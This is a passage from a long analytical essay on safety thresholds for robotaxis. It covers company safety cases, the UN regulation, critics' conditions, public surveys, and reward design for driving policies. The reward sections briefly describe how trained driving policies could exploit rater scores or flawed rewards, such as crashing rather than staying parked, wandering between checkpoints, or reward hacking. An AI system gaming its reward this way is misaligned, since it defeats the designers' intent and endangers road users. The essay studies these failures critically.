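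Waymo's staff write that a fully quantitative total of this kind is "not currently achievable" for a system with so many different sources of harm. Zoox partly agrees, saying that a measure based on likelihood and severity does not adequately cover rare emergencies. It therefore also requires the car to do at least as well as "nominal human drivers" in a separate set of simulated emergencies. Zoox also tracks traffic violations and near misses. It tests new software on public roads in modified cars with human monitors before clearing it for driverless use.

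Hommes told Axios that 3 million miles of driving had given Zoox "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That distance is enough to check the predicted rate of minor collisions. At the human rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have had four or five injury crashes over the same distance, so the evidence on injuries is much weaker. They would have had only about 0.06 fatal crashes, so the mileage provides almost no evidence about whether Zoox has predicted deaths correctly.

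Zoox says its target is to be "significantly safer" than human drivers. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) notes that the company discloses neither how much safer that means nor what figure its fleet has reached. Three weeks before publishing the framework, Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis because one had failed to detect heavy smoke and driven into an active fire scene in Las Vegas. It was the company's fourth software recall in about 13 months. The framework allows Zoox to restrict or ground its fleet when it discovers an unexpected risk, which is valuable, but the total risk Zoox calculated beforehand could include smoke only if someone had thought to model it.

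Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, has published the structure of its safety case. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Below it are claims that the vehicles drive proficiently, that they remain safe when something fails, that they can cope with misuse and unavoidable events, that the company keeps correcting problems, and that the company itself is trustworthy. Aurora divides each of these into smaller claims until it reaches ones that evidence can support. Readers can see which topics the company considers necessary and look for missing ones. But the published structure does not include the evidence for a particular lorry, so readers cannot tell from it whether the top claim is true.

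### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 make this approach a condition of approval in many countries. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft rules, a manufacturer must run a safety management system, with procedures and responsibilities for handling hazards from development to service. Internal and external auditors check this system periodically. The manufacturer must also present a safety case for the automated system, show that its simulations are credible, and monitor the vehicles and report safety problems after release.

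The audit matters because a regulator cannot retest everything whenever the software changes. A sound process for finding regressions makes a company's next version more likely to be safe, but doesn't guarantee it. Monitoring then provides evidence about whether the safety case was right.

The rules set requirements for driving behaviour, such as that the system "shall not cause a collision", but no numerical thresholds. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests. Even the comparison with a competent and careful driver is open to interpretation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed amendment to the guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the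 idea, and no method would count as better than another. One company could therefore use a modelled driver with fixed reaction times while another used examiners' judgements.

In June, governments voted on the same rules under two treaties with different effects. Under the 1958 agreement, more than half of the 62 parties took part and approved the regulation unanimously, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The vote did not bring the regulation into force. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the parties of draft Regulation No. 185, which will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them (at least 13) object within six months. If fewer object, it will enter into force around the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave the wait as roughly one month, which doesn't match the treaty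 notice.

Thirteen countries, including the United States, China and Canada, voted to add the rules to the 1998 agreement as a Global Technical Regulation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes such regulations as non-binding templates. Each government is expected to consider adopting the text through its own procedures, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country that cannot do so should say why in writing. Sidley expects that the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its own rules.

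### Who marks the test

One objection is that the developer sets its own safety targets and then judges whether it has met them. Waymo's Safety Board, for example, approves both the targets and the releases that have to meet them. The people who check the safety case are separate from those who run the tests, but they all work for Waymo. Consumer Reports warns that without outside evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" and writing them could become a "documentation exercise".

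Supporters of this view can accept the objection and ask for independent assessment. Consumer Reports proposes that NHTSA evaluate the cases itself or require outside experts to do so. An assessor could find a hazard the developer missed, or notice that the developer used the same simulator to train the policy and to produce the evidence for it. However, an assessor paid by the developer has a reason to be accommodating. Even a fully independent assessor could only check whether the policy met the developer's threshold, unless someone else had set a stricter one.

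Disclosure lets more people check the argument. Because Waymo and Zoox have published their methods, critics can point to specific gaps, such as Zoox's failure to define "significantly". But nobody outside the companies can repeat the decision without the thresholds and results. Consumer Reports wants companies to report both their crashes and the miles they drive. In its January 2026 survey, 89 percent of Americans said companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators.

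Under the 1958 agreement, the authority that grants approval can review the safety case, ask for further tests and refuse approval. Once it grants approval, other countries accept it without further controls. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked whether the powers in one paragraph of the draft also belonged to authorities in countries that receive an approved vehicle, and the British representative replied that only the authority granting approval had them. A country where the vehicle is driven may therefore depend on a review by another country's officials.

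Under US self-certification, NHTSA mostly intervenes through investigations and recalls once vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports therefore wants safety cases to supplement binding federal standards, and opposes letting a company use a claim of overall safety to avoid those standards. Federal officials could use a standard to make some decisions in place of the developer, such as setting the highest acceptable rate of illegally passing school buses. They would have to choose that rate themselves, because neither the technical standards nor the UN rules specify one.

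## The view that good averages cannot excuse particular failures

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, think a large fall in injuries should not excuse a driving policy that sometimes illegally passes stopped school buses. A safety board that weighs all its evidence together could decide the opposite and release the policy. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they accept positive risk balance as a starting point but would require a car to meet five other conditions as well.

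### The six conditions

Koopman and Widen insist that positive risk balance be judged by comparing like with like. Suppose people driving a city's mostly older cars have 4 injury crashes per million miles. In a new car with automatic emergency braking they would have 3, and the same car driving itself would have 3.6. The robotaxi would have 10 percent fewer injury crashes than the traffic around it, but 20 percent more than a person driving the same car. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the benefit of the braking system hides the harm done by the software. Waymo's record probably doesn't depend on such a subsidy, since the company also had 90 percent fewer injury claims than drivers of recent models.

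A car must also not transfer risk onto an identifiable group, particularly a vulnerable one such as children, road workers or people with disabilities. Koopman and Widen apply the same idea to time. A company that lets its policy learn by putting today's road users in extra danger is transferring risk onto them for the benefit of future road users. This is a good objection to releasing cars that are worse than human drivers, but it is weaker against RAND's early-release scenario, in which the first cars were already 10 percent safer.

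Under the condition on negligence, the software must follow the same law as human drivers. If a driver runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, 40 years of perfect driving may reduce the penalty but do not remove the guilt. Koopman and Widen write that "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want negligent driving to be vanishingly rare, and they think a company that finds a traffic law too strict should lobby to change it.

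Koopman and Widen also expect defensive driving. In one of their examples, based on a 2022 crash, a robotaxi began a left turn in front of a speeding vehicle because a road marking required that vehicle to turn. The vehicle went straight instead, and the robotaxi stopped in its path. The other driver may have deserved most of the blame, but a careful driver would have waited. They therefore want a fleet to do better than human drivers both on crashes that are its fault and on all crashes. A fleet that often brakes for no reason might pass the first comparison but fail the second, because other drivers keep running into it.

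The company should follow safety standards such as ISO 21448 and UL 4600, because nobody can measure the death rate of new software at launch, and a sound process gives people some reason to believe the company's prediction of it. The car should also pose no unreasonable risk in any single behaviour. US recalls mostly work this way already, since NHTSA usually acts on a specific defect, whatever the vehicle's overall crash rate.

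The last condition covers ethics and fairness. It includes being open about incidents and avoiding a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a machine's failure. After Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the safety driver took a plea deal on an endangerment charge. Uber faced no criminal charge, although investigators found serious deficiencies in its safety culture. This condition is the vaguest of the six, and Koopman and Widen present much of it as a list of open questions.

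In a later essay, *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman treats such conditions as separate thresholds. If m_j is the car's result on measure j, with lower numbers better, and t_j is the worst acceptable result, the car is acceptable only if

m_j ≤ t_j for every j.

These thresholds prevent a very good result on deaths from making up for a bad one on school buses, which a weighted sum of harms would allow. They also give developers a stopping point, because Koopman sees no reason to hold back a car that meets all of them, though someone still has to choose each t_j.

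### When injuries fall overall but rise for one group

Suppose human drivers in a city injure 1,000 people a year, and a company could replace them with either of two versions of its policy:

| People injured | Human drivers | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In cars | 800 | 400 | 560 |
| On foot | 200 | 300 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 740 |

Version A injures 30 percent fewer people overall but 50 percent more people on foot. Whether a particular resident gains depends on how they travel. Let x be the share of someone's present risk that they face on foot. Version A multiplies that share by 1.5 and halves the rest, so their new risk, as a fraction of the old one, is

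0.5(1 − x) + 1.5x = 0.5 + x.

Anyone whose x is above one half becomes worse off. A child who walks to school and rarely rides in a car may well be among them, but most people who commute by car are not.

Both groups gain from version B, so it meets the condition on risk transfer. However, it injures 40 more people a year than version A, which is hard to accept for someone who counts every injury equally. Koopman acknowledges this drawback, writing that public acceptance will start with saving "potentially not-quite-as-many lives" while meeting the other constraints.

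Much of Koopman's argument predicts what the public will tolerate. He imagines US road deaths falling from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but with all the victims being children hit on school crossings by speeding robotaxis that ran red lights. He expects the children's deaths to dominate the news, whatever the industry says about the 30,000 lives saved. In another scenario, affluent passengers become perfectly safe while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples, which raises a question of fairness even if nobody protests. Koopman stresses that both scenarios are hypothetical, so they are not evidence that today's robotaxis shift risk in this way.

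### Harm without a crash

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. According to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), the letter was evidently aimed at Waymo, which had driverless operations in 11 US cities.

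A crash database would not record most of these failures. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance for four minutes and the patient dies, there is no collision to report, and the fleet's injury rate stays the same. NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency", the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers. The agency also rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and told developers to work on the problem immediately.

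The letter does not report how many incidents NHTSA found or how many miles the cars had driven. Human drivers block ambulances too, and without a rate for either group, nobody can tell which does so more often. Koopman and Widen would still want the fault corrected, because a known pattern that the developer could fix at reasonable cost is itself a reason to act.

Yoshida and Koopman, in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, add other examples, such as robotaxis driving on light-rail tracks and passengers waiting an hour for rescue from a few inches of flood water. They doubt that developers can ever train a policy on every unusual situation. They want the car to detect when it cannot handle a situation, reach a temporarily safe state and call a person who has the skills and authority to help. But stopping can cause harm, as it did when Waymo's cars stood at dark intersections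 in San Francisco, so the developer also has to consider what the stationary car will block.

### Who decides what is enough

Jack Stilgoe, a social scientist at University College London, objects to leaving these decisions to companies. In *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* (2018), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he responds to Elon Musk's claim that Tesla's Autopilot would have saved about half a million lives a year if everyone had it. Stilgoe thinks this arithmetic leaves out who gains, who loses, and how streets will change to suit the cars. He recalls that in the 1920s the US car industry persuaded cities to reorganise their streets around cars, and that people who kept walking where they always had came to be called "jaywalkers".

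Stilgoe's central argument is that a new technology is an experiment on society, so society has to learn from it as well as the machine. After a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry in 2016, killing the car's owner, investigators could tell that the car had not detected the lorry, but not why. Stilgoe complains of a "privatization of learning", in which each company improves its own software with its own data. He wants companies to share data on crashes and near misses, and he favours a regulator that tests new systems before release and monitors them afterwards, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

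Sharing logs matters because each company corrects only its own policy. When a Zoox car drove into a fire scene, Zoox could correct its policy, but another company's cars might have the same fault. If the logs were available to everyone, other companies could test their cars on the same situation. But companies might respond by collecting less data, since their rivals would benefit from it too. Stilgoe also proposes no threshold, and a democratic decision could be lenient.

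Families for Safe Streets, an organisation of people whose relatives died or suffered serious injuries in crashes, does propose one. Its *Safety First, Always*, released in June 2026, sets out a "Gain & Guard Rule" for full commercial service. Let e_i be the share of a fleet's miles in operating domain i, a_i its crash rate there and h_i the human rate. The rule amounts to

Σ e_i a_i ≤ (1/10) Σ e_i h_i, and a_i ≤ h_i for every i,

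with the same test for injuries and deaths. The fleet must be ten times safer than human drivers on average and no worse in any single domain. In Streetsblog's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), Marco Conner, the organisation's policy counsel, writes that the tenfold floor should eventually rise towards a hundredfold, closer to the safety of commercial flying. Regulators would decide when a company moves through five stages, from simulation to full service. They could also suspend a fleet for persistent violations, such as passing stopped school buses, even if nobody got hurt.

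Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, contributed to the proposal and supports it. But in *Ten Times Safer* (2026) he argues that regulators would struggle to apply the second half of the rule. Human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so in a small domain a single death would make any fleet look worse than human drivers, and zero deaths would prove nothing.

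Miller suggests judging each domain by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and unlawful behaviour, which are more common. Chance would still affect the results. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and a fleet drives 500,000 miles in each of 20 domains. At the human rate, each domain would average two injury crashes. A policy that is twice as safe everywhere has about an 8 percent chance of three or more in a given domain, and an 81 percent chance of three or more in at least one of the 20. For a policy that is ten times safer everywhere, the chance of three or more in at least one domain is about 2 percent. Miller wants regulators to agree beforehand on how to define the domains and how much driving they need to see in each.

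Miller also believes that Waymo already meets the tenfold average. Its record on serious injuries supports him, but its 82 percent reduction in injury crashes is only about 5.6-fold, and its 68 percent reduction in police-reportable crashes is about threefold. Families for Safe Streets asks for a tenfold reduction in deaths, injuries and crashes alike, so a strict regulator would keep even Waymo at an earlier stage. Miller's other complaint concerns a proposed industry fund to compensate victims without proof of fault. If each company's contribution depended mainly on its market share, the safest companies would help pay for the others' crashes.

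### How much safer people want the cars to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* According to Insurance Journal (2018), the respondents were a convenience sample of residents of Tianjin, China. Half judged risks from human-driven vehicles and half judged risks from self-driving ones. Each risk was given as a frequency, such as one death per so many kilometres, and respondents could answer "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". By comparing the groups, the researchers estimated that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. To be broadly acceptable, they would have to cut the current global traffic risk a hundredfold.

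Waymo's record on injury crashes would meet the lower figure. No company could show before release that it meets the higher figure for deaths. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than one death per 10 billion miles, a fleet would need to drive about 30 billion miles without a death. The researchers described their results as coming from "a single survey, not conclusive".

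In *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent later found the same four-to-fivefold demand in China and South Korea. When told that the two kinds of vehicle were equally safe, people accepted less risk from the self-driving kind because they trusted it less, not because it upset them more. This distrust may be reasonable if companies publish little about how they make decisions.

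Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, provide evidence for Slotkin's less flattering explanation, that people overrate their own driving. In three studies with 4,566 participants, people demanded more safety from a self-driving car than from a human driver, and those who rated themselves as safer drivers demanded more. A regulator has less reason to follow a preference that depends on such a mistake.

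These surveys mainly concern how low the total risk should be, so they give little direct support to Koopman and Widen's other conditions. A European survey reported in *An acceptance divergence?* (2022) is more relevant to who bears the risk. In it, 63 percent of respondents said they would feel uncomfortable as pedestrians near autonomous vehicles, and pedestrians cannot avoid the risk by refusing to ride.

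Preferences may also change once people have used the cars. *eHMI*, a 2021 review, cites a survey of more than 600 US drivers in which only 15.5 percent would be satisfied with full automation. The survey also suggested that people accept new vehicle technology more as it comes into use. But Yoshida and Koopman cite a recent J.D. Power study that found a "persistent gap" between growing awareness and rising expectations of safety. Researchers could better test whether preferences change by surveying the same people before and after robotaxis arrive in their city.

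### What stricter conditions cost

The most serious drawback of this view is delay. If Waymo's rates held for a fleet that would replace 100 million miles of human driving a year, keeping that fleet off the road for a year would mean about 310 extra injury crashes by Waymo's human benchmark, or over 100 by the lower IIHS benchmark. The Streetsblog opinion article *U.S. Should Scale Autonomous Vehicles Thoughtfully, Not Slam the Brakes* (2026) points out that older people, people with disabilities and night-shift workers would also lose a way to travel. Regulators can reduce these harms by letting the fleet drive in a limited domain, for instance only during hours when no school buses run.

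Critics also object that human drivers do not have to meet these conditions. Nobody refuses a new driver a licence because people their age injure too many pedestrians. Koopman concedes that the US licenses risky 18-year-olds, but replies that they are a small share of drivers and usually improve. A city full of robotaxis that drove like 18-year-olds could be more dangerous than the city is today, even if no single defect gave NHTSA grounds for a recall. The critics are also wrong about negligence, since courts do judge human drivers by what they did in the particular incident.

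That standard is hard to apply to a fleet, because the same software drives every car. Suppose a fleet illegally passes ten school buses in 100 million miles. A person who did that ten times in a year would probably lose their licence, yet the fleet's rate is 0.1 per million miles, against roughly 14 for human drivers. Counting offences without considering mileage penalises large fleets, but dividing by mileage produces the kind of average that Koopman and Widen distrust. Koopman admits that the problem is complex, but insists that regulators cannot ignore reckless driving until it kills someone.

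### What a company could test before release

Some of these conditions can serve as release tests, at least in part. Others depend on evidence that only driving in service can provide:

| Condition | Before release | Only in service |
|---|---|---|
| No negligent driving | Staged and simulated red lights, school buses and fire scenes | Violations nobody thought to stage |
| Defensive driving | Conflicts that others start, compared with a reference driver | Avoidable crashes in unfamiliar situations |
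| No risk transfer | Equally reliable detection of people of different ages, skin tones and body types, and of wheelchairs | Injuries to each group |
| Conformance with standards | An outside audit | Whether staff keep to the procedures |
| No unreasonable behaviour | Known faults, including those of other companies | New patterns in incident reports |
| No added risk across all transport | Forecasts of who will ride | Trips taken from trains and buses, and injuries per resident |

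The test for risk transfer is especially incomplete. A policy can detect everyone equally well and still pass too close to pedestrians. Suppose human drivers injure 0.2 pedestrians per million miles and version A injures 0.3. Over 80 million miles, we would expect human drivers to injure 16 pedestrians and version A to injure about 24. That gap is only twice the usual chance variation of four (√16), so even a 50 percent increase would take tens of millions of miles to establish. A regulator could order a correction or suspension because of such an increase, but could rarely know about it before release.

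Emergency scenes can be part of a release test now that NHTSA has documented the failures. Another opinion article in Streetsblog proposes that manufacturers identify situations where ordinary rules may conflict with emergency directions, and show what the car does in each, including when its confidence drops. Manufacturers would also have to specify what remote staff may authorise and how the company records it. In a staged test, a firefighter could wave the car back while the traffic light stays green, and an examiner could check whether the car obeys.

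## Whether the training objective describes the right behaviour

A policy that drives past the firefighter in such a test may need more training, or it may already do what its reward function scores highest. The convergence theorem doesn't help distinguish these cases, because it takes the objective as given.

### Crashing compared with staying parked

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the reward functions in 19 research papers from 2017 to 2020, ten of them closely. Only one of the ten papers fully described its training problem, so the researchers wrote to the other teams for the missing details.

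One simple test of a reward function compares two outcomes: the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, or it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would choose the second, so the reward function should give it the higher total. Nine of the ten reward functions reviewed allowed the comparison, and seven of them gave the higher total to the crash.

One of the seven came from a project that trained a car to drive through a roundabout. Every tenth of a second, the car earned up to 5 points for its speed and lost 0.1 for the time taken. It lost 10 points for a collision, about what it could earn in a fifth of a second at the ideal speed, and 1 point for leaving its lane. Knox and colleagues estimate that a car driving half the route at the ideal speed would collect 612.5 points, or 601.5 if it then left its lane and crashed. A car that stayed parked until time ran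 out would lose 50.

The trained car would not have sought out crashes, because a completed trip earned 1,225 points. But if every way forward were dangerous, as in a blizzard, the reward would still favour setting off. One of the seven reward functions came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues agree that real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

### How much risk a reward function accepts

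Two reward functions passed the first test. Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before each function favoured leaving it parked. Write G for the total reward of a drive, and suppose that a drive succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in the halfway crash. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Rearranging gives

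p / (1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(parked)].

The left side is the number of successful drives per crash. A successful drive covers the whole route, of length L, and a crash covers half of it. At this "indifference point", the car therefore travels

(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × L

for each collision. Any policy that crashes less often than this scores better on average than a parked car.

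One of the two reward functions was for crossing an intersection. The car lost 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, and gained 1 for getting across. A successful crossing took about 4 seconds and earned 0.8 points, a crash halfway scored −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit scored −1. Trying to cross and waiting therefore score the same on average when the car makes 9.1 / 1.8, or about 5.06, successful crossings per crash, which is a success probability p of about 0.835. On a 20-metre route, that is (5.06 + 0.5) × 20, or about 110 metres per collision. A car that crashed every 150 metres would score better than one that never moved.

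The other function was stricter, with an indifference point of about one kilometre per collision. Knox and colleagues estimated that drunk US drivers aged 16 and 17 would go roughly 2,000 kilometres between crashes, based on that age group's crash rate multiplied by 37 to account for drunkenness. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that.

The US average is 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. If the other rewards stayed the same, the intersection reward function would need a collision penalty of about 75 million points, instead of 10, to require that standard.

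Researchers have a practical reason to keep the penalty for crashing low. An untrained policy crashes constantly, and if the penalty is too high, the policy learns to stand still. *DriveMind* (2025) describes this outcome for two training methods that deducted a point for each collision and rewarded nothing else. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. Either way, the final reward function would reflect a risk that people accept.

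Specialists designed these systems, and most of them published a reward function that failed a test requiring only basic arithmetic. These were research systems, mostly in simulators, so their flaws are not evidence about the rewards that Waymo or Motional use.

### Tuning until the driving looks right

Eight of the teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions. All eight had chosen some rewards, trained a policy, watched it drive, changed the rewards and repeated this until they were satisfied.

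A reward function tuned this way fits the roads, training method and length of training that the designers used while tuning it. Knox and colleagues suspect that teams then usually train the final policy for longer. A penalty just large enough to stop a partly trained policy from cutting corners may be too small once the policy has learned how much time cutting them saves.

Thirteen of the 19 papers also rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, overtaking, or not changing lanes. Designers do this because a car that earns points only on arrival takes a long time to learn. But a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. In the racing game, the car stuck to the middle of the track because the reward favoured staying there, even though it was not the best line. Knox and colleagues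 would reward outcomes instead, and keep any hints about how to achieve them in a separate, temporary part of the reward.

They do accept trial and error when watching a policy teaches designers something about what they want. An engineer who sees a car pass a school bus and realises that the penalty for doing so was too low is using trial and error properly. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this from changing numbers until a test comes out well. A team could show the difference by writing down, before retraining, which outcome it had misjudged and why.

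Later researchers still choose rewards by their results. *CARE-Drive* (2026) compares several weights for a progress reward and reports that the best one scores 88.840 on the full test set, against 88.738 for the original reward. A gain of a tenth of a point could be chance, and a team that picks the weight by its test score needs new scenes to find out. In *HAD* (2026), policies score from 62.6 to 88.6 on the same benchmark, depending on the reward used in training. The lowest score came from a reward based on distance, which led to very uncomfortable driving. The highest came from rewarding separate measures of driving quality much like those in the benchmark. The reward clearly matters, but a policy trained on something close to the test will naturally do well on it.

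Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that many reward functions still gave every collision the same penalty, whether the car bumped something at low speed or hit a pedestrian at high speed. Nine of the papers they reviewed left out comfort. They called for a framework to validate reward functions, which the field lacked.

### Asking people to rate the driving

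Developers can ask people to judge examples of driving instead of writing a complete formula for good driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a large set of such judgements that Waymo released that year. The dataset has 4,021 short recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03 percent of driving, such as a scooter falling over in front of the car or a flock of birds on the road.

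For each rated scene, a labeller finds the moment when the car has to make a decision. A model generates up to 64 paths the car could take over the next five seconds, and software narrows these to about a dozen that differ in speed or direction. Trained raters select three paths, at least one of them good, and score each out of 10. They deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficient progress. If a path has several faults, they can deduct more at their discretion.

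A new policy's plan then gets a score according to how close it comes to a rated path. At city speeds of about 40 km/h or more, the plan may be up to 4 metres ahead or behind and 1 metre to the side after three seconds, with wider limits after five. Let e be the larger of the two errors, each divided by its limit, and s the raters' score for the path. The plan receives

s × 0.1^max(e − 1, 0).

If the plan is 5 metres ahead of a path rated 10, e is 1.25 and the score falls to about 5.6. The final figure, called the rater feedback score, uses the best match among the three paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and has a minimum of 4.

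If raters give full marks both to slowing down and to changing lanes, a policy can do either, which copying a single recorded drive does not allow. The recorded drives themselves often fall short of full marks. According to Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, the paths the cars actually took average 8.13. (They call these paths human-driven, although Waymo's dataset mixes manual and autonomous driving.)

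The floor of 4 is a weakness if engineers use the score unchanged as a reward. A plan that would hit a cyclist and a plan that is merely clumsy can both receive 4, so replacing the first with the second would not increase the reward.

### Training on preferences

Lu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, use a version of the rater score to fine-tune a policy. For each scene the policy proposes 16 plans, two for each of eight manoeuvres such as turning, slowing or changing lanes. If R is a plan's score, its advantage is

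A = (R − average R of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16).

Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The eight manoeuvres matter because training can only reinforce behaviour that the policy already produces. If all 16 plans brake late, training cannot reward early braking.

Other researchers have replaced the human judge with a model. In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Waymo, show a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, 12 paths that a policy might take. The model picks one, which produces 11 pairs of a preferred path w and a rejected path l. If π is a path's probability under the policy in training and π₀ its probability before fine-tuning, the loss for a pair is

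−log σ(β log(π_w / π₀_w) − β log(π_l / π₀_l)),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original policy. With β equal to 1, doubling the probability of the preferred path and halving that of the rejected one cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.22.

The fine-tuned policy's rater feedback score was 11.94 percent higher than before, so the model's choices evidently agree with people's to some extent. But people's judgements were used only at the end, to check the result. The model receives one camera frame per second, and a light that flashes about once a second could look steady in every frame, so an engineer would want to know how the model judges school buses before using it to train a car to respond to them.

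### Whether policies still exploit the score

Lu and colleagues identify two ways training could raise the rater score without improving the driving. The score evaluates a plan only at three and five seconds, so the path between those points could wander. It also counts only the best match among three rated paths, so a policy could learn to copy whichever highly rated path is easiest. They therefore check the plan every second during training and combine all three paths with fixed weights.

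They foresaw these loopholes and did not report a car exploiting them. Their results do show how a rising score can mislead, because much of the gain came from learning the particular scenes used in training. They trained on 338 rated sequences and held out 100. One competing system, Curious-VLA, improved by 1.33 points over all 438 sequences but by only 0.15 on the held-out ones. Their own policy improved by 1.26 points overall and 0.52 on the held-out sequences.

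When Lu and colleagues proposed plans for only one manoeuvre per scene, the score on held-out scenes rose and then fell before training ended. This may be ordinary overfitting to a small set of scenes. Whatever the cause, an engineer who watched only the training score would have trained the policy for too long. Lu and colleagues also used the held-out scenes to choose when to stop, so their reported peak of 8.21 is probably a little too high.

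Learned rewards add another source of error, because training can exploit their mistakes. *DriveReward* (2026) trains policies on a model's prediction of a rule-based score, and finds that the prediction still falls short of the computed score. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) warns that even carefully considered rewards often fail once training maximises them. Much as in the correction loop, designers train a policy on their first attempt at a reward, ask people to compare its behaviour with that of a trusted policy, and lower the reward only where it was wrongly high. The method needs someone to recognise the bad behaviour, so it works better for a car that circles a roundabout to collect points than for one that follows cyclists slightly too closely.

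### How far raters agree

Waymo's scores differ widely between the best and worst path in a scene, but a developer also needs to know how often two people would score the same path differently. Some research discards evidence of this disagreement. *DriveCritic* (2025) collects pairs of paths for which a rule-based score and human judgement might differ, such as when a driver makes slow progress for a good reason. It relies on an expert annotator and discards pairs that are too ambiguous to judge. *DriveJudge* (2026) reuses these pairs, which it describes as labelled by the language model GPT-4 and verified by people, and removes further ambiguous pairs, leaving 862.

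Leaving out pairs that people disagree on makes sense for testing whether a scoring system gets clear cases right, but it overstates how well the system represents people's views. Suppose people agree on 800 of 1,000 pairs and split evenly on the other 200. A system that scores 95 percent on the 800 clear pairs would match a randomly chosen person's view about 86 percent of the time over all 1,000, and no system could do better than 90 percent.

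*DriveDNA* (2026) measures agreement on what a car did, which is easier to judge than whether the car did the right thing. An auditor watched 240 one-minute clips and checked labels that software had assigned from the car's data. Excluding clips where the auditor was unsure, the auditor agreed with the software on 93 percent overall and on every clip of slowing before a bend. For keeping a large gap to the car in front, they agreed on only 84 percent, or 21 of 30 clips when the unsure ones are included. People would presumably disagree more about whether a gap was too large.

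Developers can treat some disagreement as a matter of taste. *Drive My Way* (2026) adapts a policy to the preferences of 25 individual drivers and tests it on five more, and *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has a similar aim. Adapting to personal preference is reasonable for how briskly a car accelerates on an empty road, but a passenger who likes short gaps also puts the people in the next car at risk without their consent.

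### Rolling through a stop sign

Many drivers slow down at a stop sign, see that nobody is coming and roll through. Tesla's driver-assistance software did the same at some intersections until the company recalled it in 2022. The law requires a full stop, but many people think that is pointless at an empty intersection.

The answer to this dispute depends on the kind of feedback. A policy that imitates ordinary drivers will learn to roll through the stop. Under Waymo's rating scheme, rolling through is a legal fault and loses 2 points. If a rater thinks the legal stop involves needless braking and poor progress, the stop also loses 2 points, and both paths score 8. Waymo could break the tie by deducting 3 points for illegality, but then Waymo itself would have decided the question.

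More ratings would measure the majority's preference more precisely, but they would not settle whether a majority of raters should be able to overrule a traffic law, or whether pedestrians' views should count for more than passengers'. If 60 percent of 1,000 people prefer that the car roll, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. With 100,000 people, it would be about 0.3.

Pricing the offence doesn't solve the problem either. Knox and colleagues point out that legal penalties include fines, lost time and even prison, which have no common unit, and that these penalties leave out harm to other people. Suppose a designer uses only the expected fine. If a full stop takes 3 seconds and a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, the delay costs about 1.7 cents. With a fine of $200, the car will stop only on streets where the police catch more than one offence in 12,000.

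Some people who favour letting cars roll through stop signs would change their minds if evidence showed that these cars injured more people than cars that stop. But if the difference were very small, people could accept the same injury figures and still disagree about whether a company may decide which laws its cars obey.

### Gilbert's argument that the choice is political

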